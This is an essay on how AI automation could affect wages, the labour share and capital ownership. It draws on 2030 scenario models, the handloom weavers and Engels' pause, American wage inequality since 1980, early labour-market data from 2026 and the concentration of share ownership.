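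The effect of automation on wages depends heavily on the supply of capital. AI runs on computers in data centres, so moving tasks to AI raises the demand for both. If investors will finance as many data centres as firms want at the usual rate of return, anyone who charges more for computing soon faces a competitor, so owners end up with more capital but earn no more on each dollar of it. Firms still need people to work with their new machines, and because nobody can manufacture more human time, they then bid up wages until the gain has gone to workers.

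Standard models describe the long run, when firms have had time to build whatever machines they want. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that under plausible assumptions, new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage, and that it raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods. This result supports the optimists, but a bookkeeper's pay can still collapse while the average rises.

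Until at least 2030, capital will be harder to expand than in those long-run models. Korinek and colleagues assume that each 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. They favour a high figure because companies can build a data centre in a year or two and raise the money anywhere in the world.

### So-so automation

Wages fall when the rise in the price of capital outweighs the savings from AI. This is most likely when AI takes over a lot of work and does it only slightly more cheaply than people did. Daron Acemoglu and the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation".

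In the worked example, three quarters of AI use is automation, and people get one new task for every four that AI takes over. If those proportions stayed the same but AI saved only 0.1 log points (about 10 percent) each time instead of 0.45, almost as much work would still move to machines, so the price of capital would still rise by more than 4 percent. But the gain that offsets this rise would shrink from 0.054 to 0.012. By the paper's approximate formulas, wages would be about 1.7 percent lower than without AI, even though output per worker would be about 6 percent higher.

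So workers are safest if AI is hardly used, but if firms are going to use it widely, workers do better when it is very good than when it is mediocre. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026) likewise argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that automation could benefit workers, depending on how good the AI is.

So-so automation also weakens the argument that a richer society can easily afford to share. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which capital is scarce, AI creates no new tasks for people, and 90 percent of its use is automation. In 2030, output is 7.2 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of that no-AI output. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of the gain in output.

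### Three scenarios for 2030

The paper's main results are three scenarios, which the economists call modest, substantial and extreme. They don't assign a probability to any of the scenarios. The percentage changes in the table are relative to an economy without AI that grows by 2 percent a year.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
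| Part of that use that is automation | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| National output (GDP) | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Wages, cognitive workers | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages, other workers | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
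| Income from capital | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the modest scenario, four years of AI add about as much output as ten months of ordinary growth. The substantial scenario is close to what the public expects. When Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and entered their answers into the model, the median result was an output gain of 8.6 percent. In the extreme scenario, output is growing by 15.4 percent a year by 2030, whereas the American economy grew by 4.7 percent in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom.

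Electricians, carers and other workers outside cognitive occupations gain in all three scenarios because their work complements AI. If AI speeds up designs and permits, for example, builders can start more projects and need more workers. Many office workers would like to move into those jobs, but changing occupation is slow. About 62 percent of American workers start out in cognitive occupations. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' wages are slightly lower in 2030 than in mid-2026, and they hold 21.5 percent fewer jobs.

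The speed at which employers cut wages determines how much of the damage is lower pay and how much is lost jobs. If cognitive wages in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, they would end up 42.2 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If they adjusted very slowly, they would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but unemployment would be 24 percent. A country that protects the wages of people who still have jobs would therefore have higher unemployment.

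The extreme scenario is also the clearest case of output rising while total pay barely changes. If output without AI is 100, workers get 60. With AI, output is 132.4 and workers get 45.2 percent of it, or about 59.8. (Korinek and colleagues add up the pay of each group instead and find a rise of 0.5 percent.) The owners of capital get the remaining 72.6, up about 81 percent from 40 without AI, so practically all of the gain in output goes to them.

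In the model, the total pay of cognitive occupations falls by 31 percent, and other workers gain nearly the same amount. The economists calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of output, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would make up cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. However, the model includes no mechanism that would make this transfer happen.

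These results also depend heavily on how much capital investors supply. If investors supplied only 1 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in its price, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2 percent lower than without AI. If they supplied unlimited capital at the usual return, the wage would be 30.1 percent higher. The labour share would be between 41 and 49 percent in either case, so it is a poor measure of how workers are doing.

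The model leaves out several things that would make the outcome worse for workers. It has no advanced robots, so the 33.6 percent gain for electricians and carers depends on nobody automating their work before 2030. It also has no slump in spending, although people who lose their jobs buy less, which can put others out of work. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician earns the full wage from the first day, but real displaced workers often take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent. And savers might demand a much higher return in an economy growing by 15 percent a year, which would leave less for wages.

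Other omissions work in the opposite direction, or could work in either. The model ignores further improvements to machines already in use before 2024, which could support the labour share. It also ignores government policy, financial crises and the value of what people do with AI at home. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, reports that some economists who reviewed the paper doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and that some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

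### When AI can do every job

Even in the extreme scenario, people still do about half of today's cognitive work and nearly all the physical work. The post-scarcity argument is usually about a later time, when AI can do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to pay in such an economy. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

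Under these premises, the cost of replacing a worker with compute caps her pay. Suppose the compute needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work could earn $30 elsewhere. No employer will pay her more than $30 an hour, because AI would be cheaper. But if AI and people are both doing this work, an employer will pay her about $30, because hiring her frees compute that can earn that much elsewhere. So her wage no longer reflects how scarce bookkeepers are, but it doesn't fall to zero.

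Wages also don't keep up with the economy. Suppose everyone in a country combined can do work that would take 100 units of compute, and each unit earns $1.

| Units of compute in use | Total income | Paid to workers | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Workers earn $100 in each row, while the labour share falls toward zero. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers could one day perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with at most about 10¹⁸ for a human brain. That estimate is highly speculative, but the labour share would become tiny long before computers came near it.

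Restrepo argues that workers as a group could not end up earning less than they do today. If total pay fell below its old level, some workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce everything the way people do now, and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy no such opportunity goes unused, so total pay must be at least as high as before. Individual workers can still lose a great deal. A worker with a scarce skill may earn very high wages until AI can do the last of her tasks, and then her pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute needed to do her work.

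The zone without AGI would compete with the AI economy for land, energy and materials. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails if such resources are scarce. He expects the harm to be limited, because AGI would help expand their supply and because wages and rents combined would still rise. That rise would benefit society as a whole, but it wouldn't help a bookkeeper who owns no land and so collects no rent.

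In this model, the cap on wages need not fall as AI gets cheaper. If every kind of work needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the compute needed to replace the bookkeeper would be worth as much as before. Her wage falls if AI improves at bookkeeping faster than at other things.

A more serious danger is that there is more compute than can be put to use, so it earns nothing, as can happen in Garicano's model. Saving compute is then worth nothing either, and if AI can work unaided, everyone with less knowledge than the AI loses their job. Restrepo rules this out by assuming that output always grows with compute. His reassurance about wages therefore depends on compute staying scarce enough to be valuable, even though the post-scarcity argument describes a world without scarcity.

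### If some essential work stays human

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Bottleneck work perhaps includes energy, logistics and science, and supplementary work perhaps includes hospitality and the arts. In his model, AGI eventually does all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the compute. People would be in a far stronger position if they kept an essential bottleneck instead.

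Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explore that possibility. They call essential tasks "weak links" because total output can be no greater than the scarcest of them allows. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, lower than in the 2030 scenarios. Part of their evidence comes from computers. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. Computing became so cheap that its share of income fell even though people used vastly more of it, as one would expect if tasks are complements.

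Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that make up a third of the economy. If *σ* is the elasticity and *f* is those tasks' share of spending, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*) raised to the power *σ*/(1 − *σ*). With *σ* at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. At 0.5 it rises by 50 percent, and at 0.75 it more than triples. The calculation holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers could produce in other jobs. It still shows why an economy with superhuman AI might be much less abundant than people imagine.

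In the long run, three outcomes are possible in their model:

- If AI eventually does every task, the capital share goes to 100 percent and growth explodes.
- If people always do a small set of essential tasks, the capital share falls to zero. Machines become so plentiful that they earn almost nothing, and all income goes to labour.
- If the set of human tasks keeps shrinking but never quite disappears, the capital share stays near 36 percent.

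The same historical data fit all three paths. If AI continues past patterns of automation, the paths look alike for the next 75 years. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes before 2060 unless people continue to do some essential task. Both projections rest on a rough measure of past automation, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT how far machines had taken over each task on a long list. Other economists expect bottlenecks to matter less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

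Restrepo would agree with Jones and Tonetti on most of the economics. They differ over whether some essential task will stay out of AI's reach for good, and no wage data can settle that today. If such a task exists, it helps workers but limits abundance. If AI became infinitely good at tasks accounting for 95 percent of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.3, output would rise to only about 3.6 times its current level, not counting anything displaced workers could add. People would keep a large share of the income because the economy would still depend on their work, so it would not yet be post-scarcity. Someone who couldn't do the remaining work, such as a bookkeeper who couldn't rewire a house, would get little of that income until she learned how.

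### Work that people want from other people

Some jobs may also stay human because customers want a person to do them. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a therapist's human touch by offering patients a team of world experts at any hour. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas instead expects spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a person's involvement. He includes teaching, nursing, childcare, hospitality, live performance, crafts and art.

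Imas bases this on how economies have changed before. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now, because people who could afford enough food spent their extra money on other things. He cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes over 75 percent of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas also describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but raised the value of an AI-generated print by only 21 percent.

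The experiment supports his claim about art better than his claim about care. A patient may prefer a human nurse regardless of whether other patients can have one. Even a real preference for humans has to persist despite a large difference in price, and bids for art prints provide little evidence about whether it would.

If the preference does last, the labour share can't fall below the fraction of income that people spend on human work, because that money goes to workers. Suppose output grows tenfold and people spend a tenth of their income on human work. A town that used to produce 100 and pay 60 in wages would then produce 1,000 and pay 100. Its workers would be two thirds better off, even though the labour share had fallen from 60 to 10 percent. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but thinks it will stay well above zero in rich countries. He is more worried about poorer countries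 whose economies depend on making commodities for rich ones.

It is unclear whether people will go on spending even a tenth of their money on one another's work. In a comment on the essay, the economist Philip Trammell objected that technology also creates new things to buy. The rich have long spent more than the poor on human performers, and people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. Yet they spend almost none of their income on performers, presumably because inventors have given them so many other ways to spend it. We therefore can't infer much from what billionaires buy today about what everyone will buy when they are that rich. Imas had said in the essay that his question was different from Trammell's, because he was asking where jobs go in rich countries once AI makes commodities cheap. Trammell replied that his own question is the one that bears on the future labour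 share.

Trammell has the better argument about the very long run, though economists dispute whether all income must eventually go to capital. Imas's view has considerable support for the next few decades, since relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans and many of its customers would resist being served by a machine. But these jobs may last without paying well if millions of displaced office workers compete for them. Customers also need income to pay for this work, and if most of that income comes from capital, many workers will depend on what capital owners choose to spend on their services.

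## What earlier automation did to pay, and what the data show so far

In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he reversed his position in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In a letter that June, he described an extreme case that anyone making the post-scarcity argument still has to address. If machines did all the work, he wrote, "there would be no demand for labor", and nobody could consume anything without owning a machine or being able to hire one.

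In his chapter on machinery, Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £7,000 in buildings and equipment and £13,000 in food and other necessities, which he uses to pay his workers for a year. They normally produce £15,000 worth of necessities, so he replaces the £13,000 and keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He is as rich as before and takes his usual £2,000, but he now has only £5,500 to pay workers with, less than half of the previous £13,000.

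Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the cotton industry probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument in 1817, when the economist John Barton put it to him in a letter. He then entered Parliament, sat on a poor relief committee, and heard repeated protests from weavers who worked at home on handlooms. The evidence is circumstantial, and some historians read the new chapter more mildly, as allowing that higher productivity would raise saving, and with it the demand for labour, in the long run.

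### The handloom weavers

The cotton industry had also given Ricardo good grounds for his earlier view. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, and by about 1795 machines had cut that to 300. The cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, so many spinners who lost their work became weavers. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Automating spinning had made weaving more valuable, much as automation makes electricians' work more valuable in the 2030 scenarios.

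Then factory owners began to mechanise weaving too. Acemoglu and Johnson give these figures for the British cotton industry, with weekly pay in old pence, of which 240 made a pound:

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 240 | 99 |
| Cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their weekly pay | 121 | 124 |

Average pay fell from about 200 pence to 108 across what was then the most inventive industry in the world. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The committee was responding to petitions from weavers, who had reason to stress their hardship, but other witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

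The power loom explains only part of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Britain had about 14,150 power looms in 1820, and in the first decade of the century they had been hardly faster than a person weaving at home. Pay more than halved while handloom weavers still did most of the weaving and more than 50,000 people joined their trade. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so displaced spinners had turned to it, and it became overcrowded. By 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms, and they were doing much more to lower pay.

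Some weavers stayed in their trade because they hated factory discipline, but they also had few other jobs to move to. The cotton factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, coal miners earned about the same in 1822 as in 1800, and the railways had not yet arrived. A weaver who was twenty in 1806 was in his fifties before wages in the rest of the economy were clearly rising.

### Engels' pause

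While weavers' pay collapsed, most British workers' pay rose, but more slowly than output. According to Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1844, as that period was ending.

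Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. The new methods were of little use without mills to house them and towns for the workers, and employers could not easily replace that capital with extra labour. He puts the elasticity of substitution between the two at about 0.2. So when technology improved faster after 1800, the demand for capital grew faster than the supply. The return on capital rose from around 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the mid-nineteenth. Workers on average saved nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their income, so higher profits paid for more investment. Eventually there was enough capital for the new technology, and from then on wages rose with output.

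Allen fitted his model only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, but it also gets the timing of changes between those years about right. When he reran it without population growth, the pause in wage growth almost vanished, because there were no extra workers to equip. Yet the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot have been the whole cause.

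This history is fairly encouraging for anyone worried about the next decade, since investors can end a shortage of data centres much faster than Victorian Britain could build industrial cities like Manchester. But the eventual rise in pay that Allen describes depended on capital needing workers. Mills couldn't run without mill hands, so building more mills made their labour more valuable. An accountant whose whole job AI could do would not benefit in this way from more data centres.

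Acemoglu and Johnson instead attribute the end of the pause to new kinds of work, in railways, engineering, repair and clerical offices, and to a shift in power as more men got the vote and trade unions gained the right to bargain. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The new kinds of work fit the dates reasonably well. The shift in power fits less well and may have done more to sustain wage growth than to start it, since wages were already growing by the 1840s and most urban working men could not vote until 1867.

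Other historians point to events that had little to do with machines. War and bad harvests made food expensive early in the century, tariffs on imported grain kept it expensive until 1846, and cheap American wheat lowered its price after 1870. Allen accepts that these events mattered somewhat, but his model produces both the stagnation and the recovery without them.

### Was there a pause at all?

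The size of the pause depends on whose wage figures one uses. These are the main estimates of how much real wages rose between 1780 and 1840, as collected by Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*:

| Estimate | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
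| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts also finds that output per worker rose by about 39 percent over those years, not 46. Clark's figures therefore show pay rising more than output per worker, and Humphries and Weisdorf's show it rising nearly as much.

The estimates differ partly because most surviving records give a day's wage, so historians have to guess how many days a year people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal Wages?*, avoid the guess by using workers paid by the year, and conclude that the older series understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Clark's optimism comes mainly from a different price index. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes made the index worse, and that even Clark's series shows a pause, though a milder one.

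Crafts keeps Allen's pay data because he sees no good reason to prefer the more optimistic data, but he finds a smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages than Allen did. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 44 percent and real wages by 27 percent. By 1850, workers had made up most of the difference.

Crafts disagrees more sharply with Allen about the labour share. Allen estimates that it fell from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60 percent. They differ because there are two ways to adjust a wage for prices. Comparing the wage with the price of what a weaver's family bought, mostly food and rent, shows how well the family lived. Finding the labour share requires comparing it with the price of what workers produced, which included a lot of cotton cloth that was quickly getting cheaper. A worker's pay could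 therefore stay a constant fraction of the value of his output and still buy him little more bread. On Crafts's figures, profits rose at the expense of landlords, whose share of income fell from 22 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860.

Crafts concludes that economists looking for a time when rapid labour-saving technology badly hurt labour's share "must look elsewhere". Progress before 1830 was slow, and steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth. His case on the labour share is stronger than Allen's because he had price data that did not exist when Allen wrote. But he agrees that mechanisation was devastating for the handloom weavers, and their losses do not depend on which price index is used. If AI raises output much faster than steam did, the British averages are a poor guide to whether workers will gain or lose.

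### Automation and American wage gaps since 1980

Better data exist for the period since 1980, when real wages fell for many Americans without a college degree. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure how much automation contributed to this fall. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and place of birth, and compared each group's hourly pay in 1980 and 2016.

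No record exists of every task that machines took over, so the researchers inferred the losses. For each industry, they estimated how much of the fall in labour's share of income they could attribute to automation, then assigned that loss to the groups that did most of the industry's routine work. Suppose automation displaces 10 percent of the work in car making, all of it routine, and men without a high school diploma are twice as likely as the average car worker to do routine jobs. Their loss within that industry is 20 percent. If half of the group's wages come from car making, and automation displaces no work in other industries, the group's overall loss is 10 percent.

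Groups with high displacement scores had much worse wage growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50 and 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure to this displacement. An industry's labour share can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker unions or less competition, but they found that these explained little. Labour share fell more in industries that bought more robots, specialised machinery and software. That makes automation a strong candidate for the main cause of the widening wage gaps, although the method still relies on the link between routine work and the falling labour share.

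In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) find a similar figure of 52 percent for the rise in inequality between groups, and give one reason some of the losses were so large. Some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union or because the employer wants to keep experienced staff. Employers save the most by automating these jobs. Suppose a job pays $30 an hour, the worker's next best offer is $22, and a machine costs $28. The employer saves $2 an hour by buying the machine, and the worker loses $8. The economy as a whole loses $6 an hour, because it spends $28 to free up labour worth $22.

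Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the loss of such premiums accounts for about a fifth of automation's effect on inequality. In an earlier version of the paper, they also calculated that this waste cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation since 1980. If that is even roughly right, much of the automation in the United States widened pay gaps while adding surprisingly little output. That would be a bad precedent for the promise of abundance, though not a decisive one, since AI that costs far less than the worker wouldn't have this problem.

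### The falling labour share and its many explanations

Along with the gaps between workers, the division of income between workers and owners has changed. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that the American labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and attribute the figures to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For their own calculations, they use a series from the Penn World Table, an international dataset, which fell by only about 0.1 percent a year from 1954 to 2019. That is a fall of roughly 6 percent over 65 years, compared with 14 percent over 32 years in the first set of figures, so estimates of the exact size of the drop are not very reliable.

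Labor's share of income is hard to measure partly because of the self-employed. A plumber who owns a van earns some of her income by working and some by owning the van, and statisticians have to decide how much to count as each. In 2013 the economists Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated that about a third of the decline in the official measure came from how government statisticians made this split.

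Economists have offered several explanations for the rest:

- Technology took over tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, or cheaper machines encouraged firms to use more of them.
- Firms moved labour-intensive production abroad.
- Large firms grew at the expense of small ones. If one firm pays out 80 percent of its income in wages and another 40 percent, the average is 60 percent when they are the same size. It is 50 percent once the second is three times as large as the first, even though neither has replaced anyone.
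- Firms with less competition raised their mark-ups, the margin of price over cost.
- Unions lost members, and with them the power to bargain.
- Housing became more valuable. National accounts treat rent as income from capital, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, cites work by Matthew Rognlie that traces much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and mark-ups, and not to productive machinery.

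These explanations overlap, and they can all be partly true. A retailer may grow large because it automated its warehouses, and then raise its mark-ups because it is large. But the choice of policy depends on which explanation matters most. If the main problem is housing, people would gain more from new homes than from a tax on robots. If it is mark-ups, competition policy might help them more than either.

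Autor and Kausik go further and argue that a falling labour share has, on the whole, raised American wages. As in the town of a hundred people, a smaller share of a larger output can be worth more. They estimate that when automation lowers the labour share by 1 percent, output per hour rises by about 3.4 percent, so the average wage rises by about 2.4 percent. They attribute 16 percent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. They find that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

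The estimate is weaker than it looks because the main term in its formula depends on the unit used to measure capital, which should not affect the sign of the result. That term is the labour share multiplied by the logarithm of capital per hour worked. With a labour share of 0.6 and capital of $250 per hour, the logarithm is about 5.5, and the main term implies that a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises wages by 2.3 percent. If the same capital is written as 0.25 thousand dollars, the logarithm is −1.4, which implies that wages fall by 1.8 percent. The second result isn't a rival estimate, because refitting the equation in thousands would change its other coefficient as well.

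Their more general point still holds without the formula, since American wages rose over those 65 years while the labour share drifted down. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that their argument assumes firms compete and that innovation caused the fall in the share. If market power caused the fall instead, they expect that power to lower wages directly. They also warn that average wages can rise while pay in some sectors falls and inequality grows.

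### Jobs and pay in 2026

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the latest figure. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 with a share below half.

This figure is not comparable with the 58.4 percent for 2019, so the gap between them does not show that workers have lost nine points in seven years. The new figure excludes the income of the self-employed. Gross domestic income also includes taxes on production and the wear and obsolescence of capital, which neither workers nor owners can spend. Chips wear out or go out of date within a few years, so a boom in data centres can lower this measure even before anyone profits from them.

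A small difference in growth rates is also enough to move the share. If total pay grows by 4 percent in a year and total income by 5 percent, a share of 50 percent drops to about 49.5. The falling share shows that owners' incomes, broadly defined, have been growing faster than employees' pay, but it doesn't show why. The decline began long before chatbots. AI may well be contributing to it now through the profits of chip makers and cloud companies, but those profits can grow without AI replacing any workers.

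Unemployment, by contrast, was low, at 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the trade publication HRD America, although the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month and hiring had stalled. The low rate rules out mass unemployment so far, but it is consistent with milder outcomes, since the "modest" scenario for 2030 adds only a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment.

Economists looking for AI's own effect therefore compare jobs in which AI can do much of the work with jobs in which it can't. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published such a comparison in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many of the tasks people use Claude to automate had not worsened relative to that of less exposed workers. McCrory found no significant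 effect of AI on the American labour market, and didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year. His explanation was that no occupation in the government's catalogue has all of its tasks handled by Claude, so people are still needed for the rest.

McCrory's employer sells the technology, which is a reason for caution, but his conclusion doesn't support the forecast of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The five years end in 2030, so the July figures are evidence against only the early end of the forecast.

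The comparison could also miss harm. A bookkeeper who loses her job and takes a worse one in a shop doesn't count as unemployed, and neither does a graduate who can't find a first job in accounting and goes back to university. If displaced office workers crowd into other occupations, both groups do worse and the gap between them hardly changes.

The clearest signs of an effect are among young workers. McCrory notes that hiring of young people into highly exposed jobs slowed over the past year. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, had found something similar in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After the end of 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady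 or grew. The drop was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks, and pay hardly changed.

In those years, technology companies were also cutting back after a hiring spree, and interest rates had risen sharply. To account for this, the Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's staff equally. It doesn't remove the effect of a decision to stop hiring only juniors, which many firms make in a slowdown. AI is a plausible cause of the fall in entry-level hiring. So far, the evidence for an effect on pay is weaker than the evidence for an effect on who gets hired.

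## Who owns the machines, and what ownership would have to look like

A bookkeeper whose wage collapses could still live well if she owned some of the machines that do her old job. This was Wilde's solution, and unlike a wage, income from ownership can continue when AI does all the work. But she would have to own enough of the machines, and most people own very little.

### How much growth makes up for a smaller labour share

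A group of people gets its income partly from pay and partly from capital, so its share of national income is

*g* = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *k*

Here *s* is the labour share, *p* is the group's part of all pay, and *k* is its part of all capital income.

A hypothetical group that earns 30 percent of all pay but only 2 percent of capital income would get 18.8 percent of national income if the labour share were 60 percent (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 2). In the extreme scenario for 2030, the labour share is 45.2 percent, which would cut the group's share of national income to about 14.7 percent. But output in that scenario is 32.4 percent higher than without AI, so the group would still be about 3 percent better off.

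To find how much growth the group needs to break even, divide its old share of income by its new one.

| Labour share | Group's share of income | Output needed to keep its old income |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18.8% | 1 times |
| 45.2% | 14.7% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 10.4% | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 4.8% | 3.9 times |
| 0% | 2% | 9.4 times |

Growth can make up for a falling labour share, but the growth needed rises steeply as the share approaches zero. An economy growing by 2 percent a year takes about 113 years to become 9.4 times as large. At 15.4 percent a year, the growth rate the extreme scenario reaches by 2030, it takes about 16 years. If the labour share fell to zero before the economy had grown that much, the group would be poorer until it had.

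At a labour share of zero, output must grow by a factor of 0.6 × (*p*/*k*) + 0.4 to compensate a group, so the result depends on the ratio of the group's share of pay to its share of capital income. A group with equal shares of both needs no growth, but no amount of growth can compensate a group that owns nothing. If the invented group had 1 percent of capital income instead of 2, output would have to grow 18.4-fold.

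The table assumes that the group keeps its 30 percent share of all pay. Office workers would lose some of their share in the extreme scenario, because their pay falls while electricians' pay rises. If the group's share dropped to 20 percent, it would be about 29 percent worse off in that scenario, despite the higher output.

### Who owns capital now

*Capital in the 22nd Century* is a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell, the economist who disputed Imas's forecast about human work, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast. It puts the American Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything, at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth figure may be too low, since estimates from the Federal Reserve's household survey are usually above 0.8. The essay originally gave 0.83, but Trammell and Patel changed it after the bank UBS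 took the underlying report offline.

Share ownership is much more concentrated than wealth in general. In 2023, the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the next 9 percent owned 39 percent. The next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. The Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth show much the same division. As of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares.

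The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost the worst asset to own when AI arrives, because nobody needs it to build computers or robots, and the very rich won't want to live in it. Much of its value also comes from being near other people and their jobs, which may matter less. They may be too gloomy, because if families use what they save on other goods to bid for homes, homeowners gain. A bookkeeper who has paid off her mortgage also doesn't have to pay rent, which helps a lot if she loses her wage. But living in the house gives her no money for food, and if she sold it, she would need another home.

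Small investors also have little access to companies that aren't listed on a stock exchange. Trammell and Patel calculate from Federal Reserve data that these companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. They attribute the rise mainly to assets such as secret technology, which outsiders find hard to value and which can lose value if the firm describes them publicly.

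### Why automation may pay owners more

Standard models in which automation raises wages assume that the return on capital eventually goes back to its usual level. Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo dropped this assumption in *Uneven Growth* (2022). In their model, fortunes occasionally break up, so people will maintain a larger stock of capital only if it pays a permanently higher return. Automation raises the return by increasing demand for capital. People receive that gain in proportion to the wealth they already have, while wages can stagnate.

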